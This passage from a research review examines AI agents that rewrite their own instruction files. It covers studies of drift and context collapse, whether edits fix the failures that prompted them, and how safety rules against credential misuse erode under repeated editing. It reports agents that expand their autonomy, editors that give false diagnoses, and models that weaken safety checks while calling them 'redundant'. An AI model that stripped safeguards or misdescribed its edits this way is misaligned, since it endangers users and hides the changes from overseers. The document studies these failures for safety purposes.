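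Xu and colleagues score such changes by searching the added lines for wording that weakens confirmation, widens tool use or expands the agent's autonomy. This file got the highest possible score for a single file. The average score across all ordinary conversations was close to that for conversations with one planted instruction to act first and confirm only when needed. These scores rate only the text and don't measure how often the agent would later do something harmful.

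Xu and colleagues attribute the harm to the whole course of the conversation rather than any single message. The record is consistent with this, but they did not test the messages separately. Turn 4 is already a request for a lasting default ("For similar operations later, default to direct handling") and might have caused much of the harm by itself.

### What repeated rewriting does to the text

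Some changes come from rewriting itself, without any new event to trigger them. Lam and colleagues give the example of a user who says, "I like mild spicy food." One round of summarising turns this into a memory that the user likes spicy food. Another turns it into a memory that the user loves very spicy food, and the agent then recommends ghost pepper wings.

This is a drawing in a conceptual paper, not an experimental result, and it combines two kinds of error. Dropping "mild" is ordinary compression, since a summary has to leave something out and qualifiers are easy to cut. Adding "very" and replacing "like" with "love" makes the text stronger without making it shorter, so compression can't explain it. Lam and colleagues call this semantic intensification but do not say what causes it. A model that sees only the last summary can't detect either error, because it doesn't have the original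 sentence for comparison.

The loss can also be sudden. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that accumulated notes while working through AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps. The agent used a method called Dynamic Cheatsheet, in which a model rewrites all the notes at every step. At step 60 the notes were 18,282 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process), and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model condensed the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored without any notes. Zhang and colleagues call this *context collapse*.

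Context collapse removed more than 99% of the text in one step rather than through many small changes. Comparing the new version with the previous one would have revealed the loss immediately. It is relevant here because the model was doing the same routine job it had done 60 times before. Zhang and colleagues present it as a case study and do not say how often it happens.

They also describe a slower tendency, *brevity bias*, in which repeated optimisation pushes prompts towards short, generic advice. They report that in earlier work on generating software tests, optimisation kept producing near-identical instructions such as "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected". That instruction is reasonable, but it leaves out the details that would have helped with a particular program.

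### Harmless alone, harmful together

Two edits that are each safe alone can be unsafe together. For example, the expense rule from the OpenClaw run, which fills in missing fields from the user's usual pattern, is fairly safe if the user checks the form before it is submitted. An instruction to act first and accept corrections later is fairly safe if the agent works from what the user entered. An agent with both instructions could submit a claim containing guessed figures that nobody has seen. Xu and colleagues do not report this happening, but both instructions were in the conversation.

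Reviewing edits one at a time easily misses such combinations, because twenty edits form 190 pairs and the reviewer makes only twenty judgments. Interactions also mean that the bound of *n* × *t* above holds only if somebody measures each edit with all the earlier ones in place. An edit that moves the measure by 0.03 when added to the baseline text might move it by 0.30 when added to the current text. Deletions can combine in the same way when an agent removes two overlapping safety rules, each on the ground that the other remains.

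### Rules from failures, none from successes

Edits usually follow failures rather than successes, and some systems are designed this way. *RIMRULE* (2026) generates rules for tool-using agents only from failed runs, though a later step removes redundant rules. In *BetaMem* (2026), a robot system's failures trigger changes to the rules for what it remembers. Each accepted version of those rules then applies during the episodes whose failures trigger the next change.

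Many small edits can make an instruction file grow. In *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026) counted 4,297 additions and 1,099 deletions of headings across 448 instruction files. Additions outnumbered deletions in all 16 categories, including sections of dos and don'ts, which had 685 additions and 145 deletions. Among changes to GitHub Copilot's instruction files, 48.2% came within two weeks of an agent's code submission that had failed or needed heavy review.

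These figures are at best weak evidence about self-editing. The edits come from code submissions by agents, but Shanto and colleagues do not separate the changes agents made on their own initiative from those people requested. Some of the additions may come from the creation of new files. An edit that follows a failure was not necessarily caused by it, and just over half of the changes to AGENTS.md files had no apparent trigger.

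Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sentry*, provide better evidence that lessons from failures can do harm as they accumulate. They used ACE, which Zhang and colleagues designed to prevent context collapse. ACE stores lessons as separate items and adds or changes a few at a time, so that old ones survive. Using a fairly small model, Ji and colleagues had ACE build a playbook on 50 tasks and then tested the agent on 50 others. Removing the lessons about failures raised the average reward on WebShop, a simulated online store, from 0.335 to 0.391, and raised completion on a set of web-browsing tasks from 0.562 to 0.643.

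In one run the agent found a product that matched the request but kept comparing alternatives and never bought it. Three of its rules, all drawn from earlier failures, encouraged this. Ji and colleagues explain that such lessons are conditional. Advice to broaden a search helps after several empty results, but an agent that always has the advice in its prompt must judge at every step whether it applies, and often judges wrongly. A larger model might judge better. The playbook was still useful overall. Even with the harmful lessons in it, the agent did much better than one with no memory, which scored 0.186 on WebShop.

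One-sided feedback can make edits that would otherwise vary at random drift steadily in one direction, which depends on the failures people notice. After Summer Yue's email was deleted, her agent became more cautious. In the invented example, people noticed delays and pointless questions, so all but one of their complaints were reasons to ask less. When a question prevented a mistake, nobody had anything to complain about, so no evidence in favour of the rule was recorded.

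*Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) argues that agents should learn from clean successes, inefficient successes and recoveries as well as failures. Shanto and colleagues advise people who maintain instruction files to check whether the instructions contributed to a failure before adding a rule. Either practice would make the edits less one-sided, though neither paper tests this.

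### When edits don't add up

A long series of edits often produces a good result. ACE, for example, improved an agent through many small additions, and Zhang and colleagues report average gains of 10.6% over strong alternatives on agent tasks. Later edits can also repair earlier ones, as version 8 of the invented rule partly did.

Edits may also converge. Suppose an agent is learning how formal a user wants its emails to be, and each correction is 70% as large as the one before. If the first moves the measure by 0.03, the total cannot exceed 0.03 / (1 − 0.7) = 0.10, however many edits follow. Twenty full-sized edits could move it by 0.60. Even when the edits shrink, the agent may still settle in the wrong place.

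A later edit may not fully cancel an earlier one. An agent that deletes a rule it added last month restores the wording of its instructions but perhaps not its earlier behaviour, because its memory notes have changed in the meantime. *Layered Mutability* (2026) raises this problem about restored system prompts.

*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) formally analyses which imperfections get worse over time in an idealised agent that can change itself at will. The agent tries to maximise a total of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less by a factor γ per step. If it has slightly wrong goals or beliefs but always chooses the option it judges best, the ability to modify itself does no extra harm in the worst case. It rejects any modification that looks harmful by its present standards, so the error stays the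 same size.

An agent that sometimes picks an option up to ε worse than the best can accept a modification that will eventually be disastrous. A loss far in the future counts for so little today that the choice can still be within ε of the best. The worst-case loss after *t* steps is ε/γᵗ⁻¹, where γ is the discount factor, up to a maximum of 1/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.03 and γ = 0.9, the worst-case loss is about 0.22 out of a possible 10 after 20 steps and reaches the full 10 by step 57.

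These are worst cases for an agent that nobody corrects, and a language model with an editable text file is not a maximiser of this kind. But the analysis shows that limiting the error at each step does not guarantee a small eventual loss, and that some errors do not grow at all.

### Drift or authorised adaptation?

A large change may be what the user wanted. Someone who gets forty routine enquiries a day might be delighted with version 9 of the messaging rule. So the size of a change doesn't show whether it is drift or authorised adaptation. Its quality doesn't either, because an agent can improve its instructions without anyone's approval.

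The difference is whether a person with the authority to decide understood the overall effect of the current instructions and accepted them. Cumulative drift is measured from the last version a person knowingly approved, so this approval resets it to zero, while good performance alone does not.

Giving an agent general permission to edit is not the same as approving the changes it makes. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) defines a self-evolving agent partly as one that decides when and what to change without human approval at each step. Someone who switches on such an agent has authorised a process but has not yet seen its results. OpenClaw's line telling the agent that SOUL.md is "yours to evolve" gives this kind of permission.

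A specific request authorises more, but only what it asks for. In the run that Xu and colleagues describe, the user repeatedly asked for direct handling and finally asked the agent to extend it to similar tasks, so the user authorised much of the result, though other parts are doubtful. At turn 16 the agent listed "auto-persistence" among the habits it would carry into the next session, but the user had asked it to write down its current defaults, not to save new ones automatically from then on. It is also unclear whether somebody who wanted fewer interruptions while preparing a meeting would expect the agent to stop asking in other kinds of work.

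The text of an edit often doesn't show whether the change is harmful drift or a legitimate update. Xu and colleagues built a filter in which other language models examine each change to the agent's files and undo any they judge dangerous. It removed nearly all the wording that counts as harmful under their score, but it also undid between 48% and 61% of the changes they classed as benign. They suggest asking the user to confirm doubtful changes instead of rejecting them. Lam and colleagues regard telling drift from a legitimate update as an open problem. In their example, a user moves house, and a filter that rejects whatever contradicts the stored facts would reject the new address.

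Having the user approve every edit doesn't fully solve the problem either. If the user had read and accepted each version of the one-line messaging rule, version 9 would be authorised even if they had forgotten version 0, because people are entitled to change their minds gradually. But in a file of several thousand words, a user who sees only the changed line has approved only that line, and may never have considered how it interacts with the rest.

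## Does each edit do what the agent says it is for?

Someone who approves a one-line change to an instruction file usually reads the new line and the agent's reason for it. In giving that reason, the agent claims that a certain failure prompted the edit, and often says what caused the failure. It also implicitly predicts that the new wording will prevent such failures without doing much harm elsewhere. In the invented messaging rule, the agent justified version 6 by pointing to a hotel booking that lapsed while the user was on a flight. The user could confirm that this happened, but it doesn't show how often the new exception would apply.

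If agents often wrongly predict what their edits will do, nobody can work out the cumulative drift by adding up their stated reasons, even if every reason is sincere. Researchers have tested these predictions mostly in systems that revise themselves to score better on tasks where every answer is right or wrong.

### A randomised test

*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (Rong He, 2026) tests whether an edit responds to the failure that prompted it. An agent attempts several tasks and fails some. A program picks one of the failures at random and shows it to an editor, which may be the agent itself. The editor writes a revised agent, which attempts the tasks again. If the editor used what it saw, the revised agent should succeed on that task more often than on the others the original agent failed. The idea comes from a 1943 experiment by Luria and Delbrück on whether mutations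 in bacteria respond to the condition that selects them.

The test is valid because the target is chosen at random. Some failures are easier to repair than others, and an editor that picked its own target might pick an easy one. If a randomly chosen target has no influence on the edit, it is as likely as any other failure to be repaired. When such an edit repairs 3 of 20 failures, the chance that the target is one of them is 3/20, however hard each task is. Adding up these chances over many edits gives the expected number of target repairs if the edits ignore their targets.

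Rong He separates three quantities. Let *Y* be 1 if the revised agent gets a task right and 0 if it gets the task wrong.

- *Directedness* = *Y*(target) − the average of *Y* over the other failures.
- *Category-level spread* = the average of *Y* over other failures in the target's category − the average over failures in other categories.
- *Net score change* = (failures repaired − correct answers broken) / number of tasks.

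Suppose an agent answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong, 5 of them about dates. The editor sees one of the date failures. The revised agent gets that question right, along with 2 of the other 4 date failures and 3 of the 15 failures elsewhere, but it gets 8 questions wrong that it had answered correctly before. Directedness is 1 − 5/19, or 0.74, and spread is 2/4 − 3/15, or 0.30. The net score change is (6 − 8)/100, a loss of 2 points. If the agent gave "I got a date question wrong" as its reason for the edit, that would be true, and the edit would have fixed that question, but the agent would be slightly worse overall.

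An excellent edit can also have zero directedness. If one bad rule causes every failure, deleting it fixes them all, so the targeted failure improves no more than the others.

### Code edits in the Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) presents a system that keeps an archive of coding agents and has selected agents modify their own code. The system usually picks one of an agent's failed tasks at random. A reasoning model reads the log of that task and proposes an improvement, which it is told to keep general, and a coding agent then implements the proposal. These edits change program code, so they are only indirect evidence about standing instructions. But the public logs record the target and the outcome on each task, so they can be used to check whether an edit did what it was meant to do.

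Rong He found 145 usable edits in six runs of the system and its variants. Twelve edits repaired the failure they targeted, against 16.4 expected if the target made no difference. The edits repaired 8.3% of targeted failures and 11.6% of other failures, a difference of −3.3 percentage points (95% interval −8.2 to +2.0). The main statistic works like a series of bets that each edit will repair its target, at odds that are fair if the target is irrelevant. A starting stake of 1 would have to grow to 20 to count as evidence at the 5% level, but it ended at 0.15.

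The test could have missed a small advantage, although Rong He estimates that a related test would have detected an 8-point advantage 89% of the time. The result also doesn't show that the diagnoses were false. Early in the main run, three different failures led to the same proposal, which was to let the agent edit a range of lines instead of rewriting whole files. That may be a good change whichever failure prompts it, and the coding agent that implements a proposal never sees the failure.

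An edit's side effects matter more to anyone reading the agent's reasons for it. Of 58 tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, a typical edit repaired about 7 and broke about 6. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, because the system evaluated each agent only once. An accurate account that listed only the repairs would still leave out nearly half of the changes.

The best agent in the main SWE-bench run nevertheless scored 50%. This doesn't show that the reasons behind the edits were right, because selecting the better results can raise the top score that much even when the edits do nothing on average. Rong He simulated the run with edits of that kind, letting the system build on the better results, and the median top score was 51%. *Self-Harness* (2026) reports that the edits its system kept matched the main failures seen beforehand, but those edits had passed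 a validation test, so they are a favourable sample.

In one variant of the Darwin Gödel Machine, every working revision replaced its parent, regardless of its score. The score started at 20% and never rose above 23.3% in 80 rounds. An OpenClaw agent that edits its own SOUL.md is closer to this variant, since nothing tests the edit before the next session.

### Instructions that repair one answer and break others

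In two further studies, Rong He had small open models revise written instructions. The first study used Qwen3-4B as both agent and editor. The agent answered 180 reasoning questions in six categories using a short set of instructions called its playbook. The editor saw one failed question with the agent's response and the correct answer, wrote a diagnosis, and then wrote a new playbook.

This time the edits clearly responded to the failure. Of 27 revisions to a sound three-line playbook, 14 fixed the failure they targeted, compared with 7.6 expected by chance. But the average score fell by 19 points from 79.4%, and only 4 of the 27 revisions scored higher than the original. On average, a revision fixed about 10 failures and caused about 44 new ones.

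Much of the damage came from rewriting an instruction in the playbook that had little to do with the target. It told the agent to keep its reasoning short and to finish with a line beginning "Answer:". Revisions that kept this instruction lost 4.9 points on average, and revisions that rewrote it lost 26. Many of the broken answers therefore failed on form, for example because the agent ran out of space before giving an answer. Allowing longer outputs and marking more leniently reduced the average loss to 9.8 points. *STEVE* (2026) describes a related problem in prompt optimisation, where very specific instructions for hard cases can make a prompt work less well on simpler ones.

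The results were better when the playbook contained a mistake that caused failures. Rong He planted three bad rules, and the agent followed two of them, rounding arithmetic results to the nearest ten and writing counts in words. The score dropped to 53.3%, and many failures now had a common cause in the text. Revisions repaired 17 of the 28 failures they targeted and also helped with other failures in the same category. They raised the score by 5.4 points on average, and 21 of the 28 revisions scored higher than the playbook with the planted rules.

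The second study followed a plan fixed in advance and scored the revisions on separate test questions. For each target failure, the editor saw either that failure or a different one from the same category. Seeing the target failure raised the target's repair rate by 20 points for Qwen3-4B (95% interval 8.5 to 31.8). For Phi-4-mini, another small model, the increase was 7 points and not statistically significant.

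The editor could no longer change the line about answer format, and the damage was far smaller. Qwen's revisions of the sound playbook lowered test accuracy by 0.2 to 1.0 points, depending on the condition. Protecting that line may well be the reason, but the studies also differ in other ways.

One comparison in the second study separates an edit's reason from its effect. With the rounding rule planted again, the editor saw a failure from an unrelated category but could change only the arithmetic section. Qwen's revisions still repaired 65% of the test errors that the rounding rule caused, compared with 8% when the editor saw the same kind of irrelevant failure and could rewrite everything. The editor's account of the failure presumably concerned a date or a set of directions, but the benefit came from restricting its edits to the arithmetic section.

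Rong He also ran chains of eight edits, keeping each edit that did not lower a validation score. In chains that started with the planted rounding rule, test accuracy rose by 13 to 15 points. GEPA, the prompt optimiser with an acceptance gate, gained about as much. The chains and GEPA all did this by removing the bad rule. When they started from the sound playbook, none gained more than 0.6 points on average. An agent that already has good instructions can keep finding reasons to edit them when there is little left to gain.

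### False diagnoses

The planted rules can also be used to check whether the editor understood the failure. In the first study, Rong He examined 18 diagnoses of failures that the rules had caused. The editor never described a rule as mistaken. In 5 of the 6 diagnoses involving the rounding rule, it blamed the agent for applying the rule where the question did not call for rounding, although the rule covered every arithmetic answer. These five diagnoses still identified the right rule, and all five revisions limited it and repaired the target.

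Results were much worse for the number-words rule. The agent had followed the rule by answering "five" where the correct answer was "5". Yet 6 of 12 diagnoses included the false claim that it had not followed the rule. Somebody reading one of these diagnoses without the agent's answer would probably find it plausible. None of the 12 revisions removed the problem, and two made the bad rule firmer.

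The editor was instructed to keep the final-answer format rules, which might explain why it left this one alone. But after that instruction was relaxed, only 1 of 11 new revisions neutralised the rule. The count of false diagnoses is less certain because a single coder classified the texts. Rong He says in the main text that the coder was an AI assistant, but claims in a closing statement to have classified them personally.

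A false reason can also lead to a higher score. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet improve prompts using feedback on its answers. In some runs, they deliberately supplied wrong answers as the correct ones. They found no significant loss of accuracy on any of three question sets, though their tests could have missed modest losses. They think the feedback mostly produces general advice about format and method, which helps whether or not the particular criticism is right.

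Melcer and colleagues traced one successful prompt in detail. The task was to solve logic puzzles about who is lying, where the right answer for some characters is "unknown". A model acting as critic wrongly wrote that one such puzzle had a definite solution, and the optimiser turned this into a rule that the puzzles are "ALWAYS designed to have definitive answers". The rule is false, but it raised accuracy because the agent had been giving up too often. The agent will presumably now invent answers for puzzles that have none, which the improved average doesn't show.

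### Predicted repairs and unforeseen damage

*Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the predictions an agent makes when it justifies individual edits. In this system, GPT-5.4 revises a coding agent's prompt, tools, memory and control code over ten rounds. For every edit, the model must record the evidence, the supposed cause, the tasks it expects to fix and the tasks it might break. These predictions can then be compared with the results of the next round of tests on 89 tasks.

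| Prediction | Share of predictions that came true | Share of actual changes predicted in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks the edits would fix | 33.7% (6.5% for random guesses) | 51.4% (10.6%) |
| Tasks the edits would break | 11.8% (5.6%) | 11.1% (5.4%) |

The model was about five times as good as chance at naming the tasks its edits would fix, so its reasons were informative. It foresaw only about one in nine of the tasks that got worse, even though it had to list them, which an ordinary self-edit does not require. Some of the unforeseen effects were good. In the first round, the model added 68 lines of general rules to the system prompt, aimed at 14 tasks, and the rules also fixed a database-recovery task that it had not named.

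The process as a whole raised the success rate from 69.7% to 77.0%. When Lin and colleagues put only the revised system prompt into the original agent, the rate fell from 69.7% to 67.4%, a small drop that may be partly noise.

Other systems vary widely in how much harm their edits do. *Harness-R1* (2026) reports a trial in which Gemini-3.5-Flash saw full records of an agent's failures at simulated household tasks and wrote 39 valid patches to the code around the agent. Of these, 21 lowered the success rate, 12 raised it and 6 left it unchanged. The worst patch forced the agent to put down the first of two objects before it had collected the second, and success on that batch fell from 7 in 10 to none. The patches in *AutoSaddler* (2026) did better, with fix rates of 57–59% and regression rates of 14–19%. In that study, patches meant to steer the model's behaviour caused more regressions than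 patches that gave it new capabilities.

Checking predictions can limit the harm from a wrong diagnosis. In *One Recipe, Many Harnesses*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a similar record of predictions. They report that an edit based on a wrong diagnosis typically doesn't have the predicted effect, so the system reverts it. But they validate each version as a whole, so a harmful edit might survive alongside a more useful one.

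An agent can therefore be truthful about why it made an edit and still miss some of the edit's effects. It has usually just examined the failure it is trying to fix, while the damage occurs on tasks it was not looking at. This is a reason not to treat an incomplete rationale as a sign of deceit. These experiments measure task success, not honesty or whether an edit changes an agent's values. Editing a persona file could have smaller or larger side effects than those measured here, and they would be harder to count because there is no answer key for changes in manner or priorities.

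### What later edits take away

An edit can also work as the agent intended until a later edit overwrites it. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* by giving agents a series of tasks whose type changed every 50 tasks, without telling the agents. They used Gemini 3.6 Flash with three methods of self-revision on four such series, and re-tested every type of task after each block of 50.

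| Method | What it changes | Gain on a task type right after its own block | Loss on it during other blocks | Average gain at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank | Stored notes, of which the agent loads the closest match | 3.3 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| GEPA | A strategy section in the system prompt | 6.2 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Meta-Harness | Prompt, memory and skill files, and control code | 2.2 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

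The figures are percentage points, averaged over the four series. The loss column combines harm to performance on a type of task before the agent reached it with forgetting afterwards. All three methods improved the agent's performance on average, and GEPA produced both the most learning and the most loss. GEPA rewrites one text that applies to every task, so a rule written for one type of task also affects the others. In one series, it filled the prompt with instructions for exploring databases, which lowered accuracy by 6.8 points on a type of request to software services that the agent had not yet received.

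The clearest reversal was in how often the agent asked for clarification. In one block, users left out details the agent needed, and the agent was supposed to ask for them. In the next, users supplied everything and the scoring penalised unnecessary questions. After the first block, GEPA's agent asked for clarification in 29.8% of the test cases with missing details, and its accuracy on those cases was 15.5 points above the start. After the second block, it asked in only 11.2% of them, and its accuracy was 2.5 points above the start.

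Meta-Harness did the same in another series. It had given its prompt, memory and skill files a rule against guessing missing details. A later edit replaced the rule in all three with instructions to act immediately, and the rate at which the agent asked questions fell from 60.8% to 8.5%. The edit had passed an acceptance gate, but the gate tested only the kind of task the agent was working on at the time. Chen and colleagues do not report the model's reason for the edit. A reason such as "unnecessary questions are lowering the score" would have been true but would not have shown that the agent had also stopped asking necessary questions.

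An agent can lose what it has learned when it condenses its instructions, as well as when it adds new ones that contradict the old. When a different type of work arrived, GEPA condensed seven sections on database queries, totaling 3,386 characters, into one section of 1,034 characters. By the end of that series, a gain of 4.0 points on one of the databases had disappeared. In another series, GEPA added new sections and kept the old ones word for word, and nothing it had learned was lost. Chen and colleagues found no reliable pattern in when GEPA condensed old sections and when it kept them.

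Mixing the types of task from the start did not solve the problem. GEPA's final gain on the longest series fell from 5.8 points to 0.9 when the types arrived in random order, as rules for different work had to share limited space in the same prompt. ReasoningBank avoided forgetting when the types of work were very different, because it did not edit the prompt and loaded only the most similar note. But requests with and without missing details look almost identical, and by the end, 52% of the cases that called for a question retrieved a note from the block that penalised questions.

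The agents had no instruction to protect what they had learned earlier. Telling them that old kinds of task might return could well have reduced the losses, but Chen and colleagues did not try it.

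## Do safety rules survive repeated self-editing?

The Meta-Harness agent stopped asking for missing details because its gate tested only the work at hand. A test with details missing exposed the loss at once. Other losses stay hidden even in a test of the right kind. If two rules in an instruction file prevent the same harm, an agent can delete one and still pass every safety test, because the remaining rule still prevents that harm. In *Masked Erosion*, Liu and Long (2026) studied this in 411 editing loops, probably the most direct test yet of whether written safety rules last.

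### Four rules against one mistake

In the main experiment, an agent does errands for one of several users in AppWorld's simulated apps, using notes that contain login details. Some tasks are traps in which the note for the app the agent needs contains another user's working password, which the task never requires. A program judges harm without using a model, flagging anything the agent does while logged in as the other user and any change to that user's account.

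Four pieces of text guard against this mistake. So and colleagues measured the harm under all 16 combinations of them. With their main model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each rule on its own gave these results:

| Rule | What it does | Trap runs with harm when it is the only rule |
|---|---|---|
| Owner label | Puts the owner's name at the start of every note | 0% |
| Match check | Allows a noted password only if it matches the requester's own | 0.8% |
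| General ban | Forbids using anyone else's credentials or account | 16.7% |
| Account check | Has the agent confirm after login that the account is the requester's | 41.7% |
| No rule | | 69.2% |

A set of rules counts as protected if harm occurs in at most 5% of trap runs. The owner label and the match check each meet that standard on their own. The results understate how well the account check works, because the program counts the check itself as misuse when the agent is logged in to the wrong account.

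### How a rule disappears without a failed test

Each loop starts with all four rules and usually runs for eight rounds. In each round, a proposer changes the text, and an acceptance gate runs the old and new versions on the same batch of tasks. A batch normally has 40 tasks, about four of which are traps. The simplest gate, called *greedy*, keeps the new version if it solves more tasks than the old one.

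In an invented example of what can go wrong, an agent with no rules would misuse a password in 70% of trap tasks. Two rules, an owner label and a match check, each fail to stop it 5% of the time, and the failures are independent. A cheaper model follows the owner label equally well but ignores the match check 80% of the time.

| Harm in trap tasks | Both rules | Match check only | No rule |
|---|---|---|---|
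| Current model | 0.7 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.2% | 0.7 × 0.05 = 3.5% | 70% |
| Cheaper model | 0.7 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 2.8% | 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% | 70% |

The agent deletes the owner label to save space, which raises harm from 0.2% to 3.5% under the current model. Four trap tasks have only about a 13% chance (1 − 0.965⁴) of revealing any misuse, so the batch usually looks clean. If the agent also happens to solve one more task with the shorter text, the gate accepts the edit. If the operator later switches to the cheaper model, the agent misuses passwords in 56% of trap tasks instead of 2.8%. If the agent instead deletes the match check in a later round, harm rises to 70% under either model.

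So and colleagues call a deletion *masked* when the agent is protected both before and after it. What the agent loses is *margin*, the smallest number of further deletions that would leave it unprotected. If *T* is the current set of rules and *h*(*T*′) is the harm rate with only the rules in *T*′, then

*m*(*T*) = min { |*T* \ *T*′| : *T*′ ⊆ *T*, *h*(*T*′) > 0.05 }.

In the invented example, the first deletion lowers the margin from 2 to 1. The real set of four rules also starts with a margin of 2, because removing both the owner label and the match check raises harm to 5.8%, just above the limit.

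Masked deletions had little measured effect, as expected from the mechanism. They caused new harm in 1.6% of trap tasks (upper bound 2.8%), compared with 42.2% for deletions that left the agent unprotected. A batch with four traps would reveal the harm from masked deletions in about 6% of decisions.

A similar build-up can happen with ordinary performance. *HarnessX* (2026) describes a gate that rejects any edit that breaks even one previously solved task. Five edits of the same type passed, and then a sixth brought a visible 14.0% drop in task scores, although no single edit had broken the gate's rule. The result does not concern safety.

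### Deleting the rules one at a time

In 393 of the 411 loops, the proposer was a program that picked one of the remaining rules at random and suggested deleting it. These loops measure how well a gate blocks proposed deletions, but not how often an agent would propose them itself. The results below come from six AppWorld loops per gate with DeepSeek. The last column shows what happened when So and colleagues gave the final texts to Qwen3-30B, a much weaker model.

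| Gate | Accepts the new version if | Loops that became unprotected | Average final margin | Harm under Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | It solves more tasks | 5 of 6 | 0.33 | 48% |
| Batch veto | It also causes no new harm in the batch's trap tasks | 1 of 6 | 0.83 | 40% |
| Large audit | It solves more tasks and passes 120 extra trap runs | 0 of 6 | 1.17 | 21% |
| Leave-one-out | It solves more tasks and stays protected with any one rule removed | 0 of 6 | 1.33 | 4% |
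| Significance test | The improvement is too large to put down to chance | 0 of 6 | 1.83 | 0.4% |

The greedy gate accepted 48% of the proposed deletions, many of them by chance, since it would also have accepted 36% of edits that changed nothing. With the final versions of the text, the agent solved 35.8% of a fresh set of ordinary tasks, slightly fewer than the 40.0% it solved with the original, so losing its safeguards did not make it better at these tasks.

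The large audit kept all six loops from becoming unprotected, but five ended one deletion away from that state. The audit measures harm under the current model, where the missing rules made almost no difference.

In one loop under the batch veto, the gate accepted three deletions in a row, which removed the account check, the owner label and the general ban and left only the match check. Harm rose from zero to 2.5% under DeepSeek. Under Qwen3-30B, the same text led to misuse in 57.5% of runs.

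This gap appears in more than one loop. Among final texts that still protected against misuse by DeepSeek, Qwen3-30B misused passwords in 30% of runs with texts from gates without a significance test and 0.4% with texts from the significance gate (95% interval for the difference 16 to 47 percentage points). Rules that are interchangeable for one model may not be for another, and Qwen3-30B, the weaker model, depended mainly on the owner label. It misused passwords in 2 of 200 runs when the text kept that label and at least one other rule, in 9 of 40 when the label was alone, and in 89 of 200 without it.

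But Qwen3-30B solves only about 5% of ordinary AppWorld tasks, so few people would use it for this job. Under GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, which can do the work, the corresponding gap was 2.5 points, with intervals that reach down to zero. The experiment shows that a lost safeguard can matter after a change of model, but it didn't measure how often operators change models without retesting the instructions.

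### When a safety rule slows the agent down

The significance gate did well in AppWorld because the rules there barely reduced the agent's performance, so deleting one rarely produced a convincing gain. The gate compares the two versions on the tasks that only one of them solved. If the new version solved five such tasks and the old version solved none, the probability of this happening by luck is 1 in 32, and the gate accepts the new version. If the new version solved four and the old version none, the probability is 1 in 16, which is too high to pass at the 5% level.

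A rule that really hinders the agent's work will fail this test. In OpsSim, a second environment built by So and colleagues, an agent clears out stale entries from a simulated computer service. In trap tasks, the notes suggest a shortcut that would also delete an entry still in use. One of the four rules requires the agent to ask the owner before deleting anything. When the agent had only three steps per task, it solved 30% of ordinary tasks with all four rules and 100% with none. Under the significance gate, 7 of 12 loops then became unprotected, against 11 of 12 under the greedy gate. With a fourth step, the rules did not reduce the share of ordinary tasks solved in the calibration runs, and 2 of 12 loops became unprotected under the significance gate.

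Another experiment directly varied how much the rules reduced task success by having the owner sometimes fail to reply. When the reduction was 0, 3, 8, 15 and 32 percentage points, the safety rules were lost in 0, 0, 1, 6 and 4 of the six loops using the significance gate, respectively.

Testing on larger batches can make this worse because it gives the gate better evidence that a rule lowers task performance, but hardly any about what the rule prevents. When the rule about asking the owner lowers performance by 15 points, deleting it gains roughly three tasks in a batch of 20. That is too few for the gate to act on, and all six loops stayed protected. In a batch of 40, deleting it gains about six tasks, and all six loops lost protection. With batches of 120, five of six loops lost protection when the rule lowered performance by only 3 and 8 points, though these batches repeatedly drew on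 the same 60 ordinary tasks, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

### What a model does to the rules when it writes the edits

In 18 further AppWorld loops, DeepSeek wrote the edits itself, with the goal of making the instructions less work to follow. It usually rewrote the check inside a rule and rarely deleted the whole rule, so the text still looked like a safeguard.

For example, the original account check applied after every login. One rewrite limited it to cases where the agent had used "a note whose owner is uncertain or not clearly you". An agent that has mistaken someone else's password for the user's own isn't uncertain, so the check no longer runs in the case it was written for. When each version was tested as the only rule in the text, harm occurred in 38% of trap runs with the original and 63% with the rewrite.

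The gates accepted 10 edits to safety text, and 7 of them relaxed a check. On fresh tasks, the 10 edits raised success by an average of 7.5 percentage points (95% interval 0.7 to 16.3).

DeepSeek gave each edit a title, which is close to a reason for that edit alone. Three of the seven edits that relaxed a rule had titles describing the check they removed as "redundant". This was roughly true under DeepSeek with the other rules in place. But a user who read only the title "Streamline credential verification" would not know that a check had become weaker. Even an honest claim that a rule is redundant holds only while the other rules stay the same, and the next edit may change them.

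To see how much less effective the rewritten rules were, So and colleagues took them from the final texts and tested each one alone. The rewritten account checks and match checks let through 32.5 percentage points more harm than the originals (95% interval 21.5 to 43.8). This average covers eight rules, but in five cases so little remained that no rule could be extracted, so the test ran with no safeguard. In the other three, all account checks, the increase was 19.4 points (7.8 to 30.6), which is the better estimate of how much rewording weakens a rule that survives.

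The damage was much smaller in the full system. The final texts with weakened rules caused no harm under DeepSeek, Luna or Sol. Under Qwen3-30B, they led to harm in 5.7% of runs (1.8% to 11.1%), compared with none for the original text.

The type of edit also seems to matter. In a separate trial of proposed edits, a model judge flagged weakened safeguards in none of the 40 edits that only added tips, 8 of 50 full rewrites, 11 of 50 consolidations, and 12 of 50 edits meant to cut costs. The exact rates are doubtful, since a manual check of three flagged proposals per method confirmed only one of the three full rewrites. But the pattern makes sense, because a model condensing a text must cut something, and overlapping rules are the obvious candidates.

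### Rules that stay in the file but lose their force

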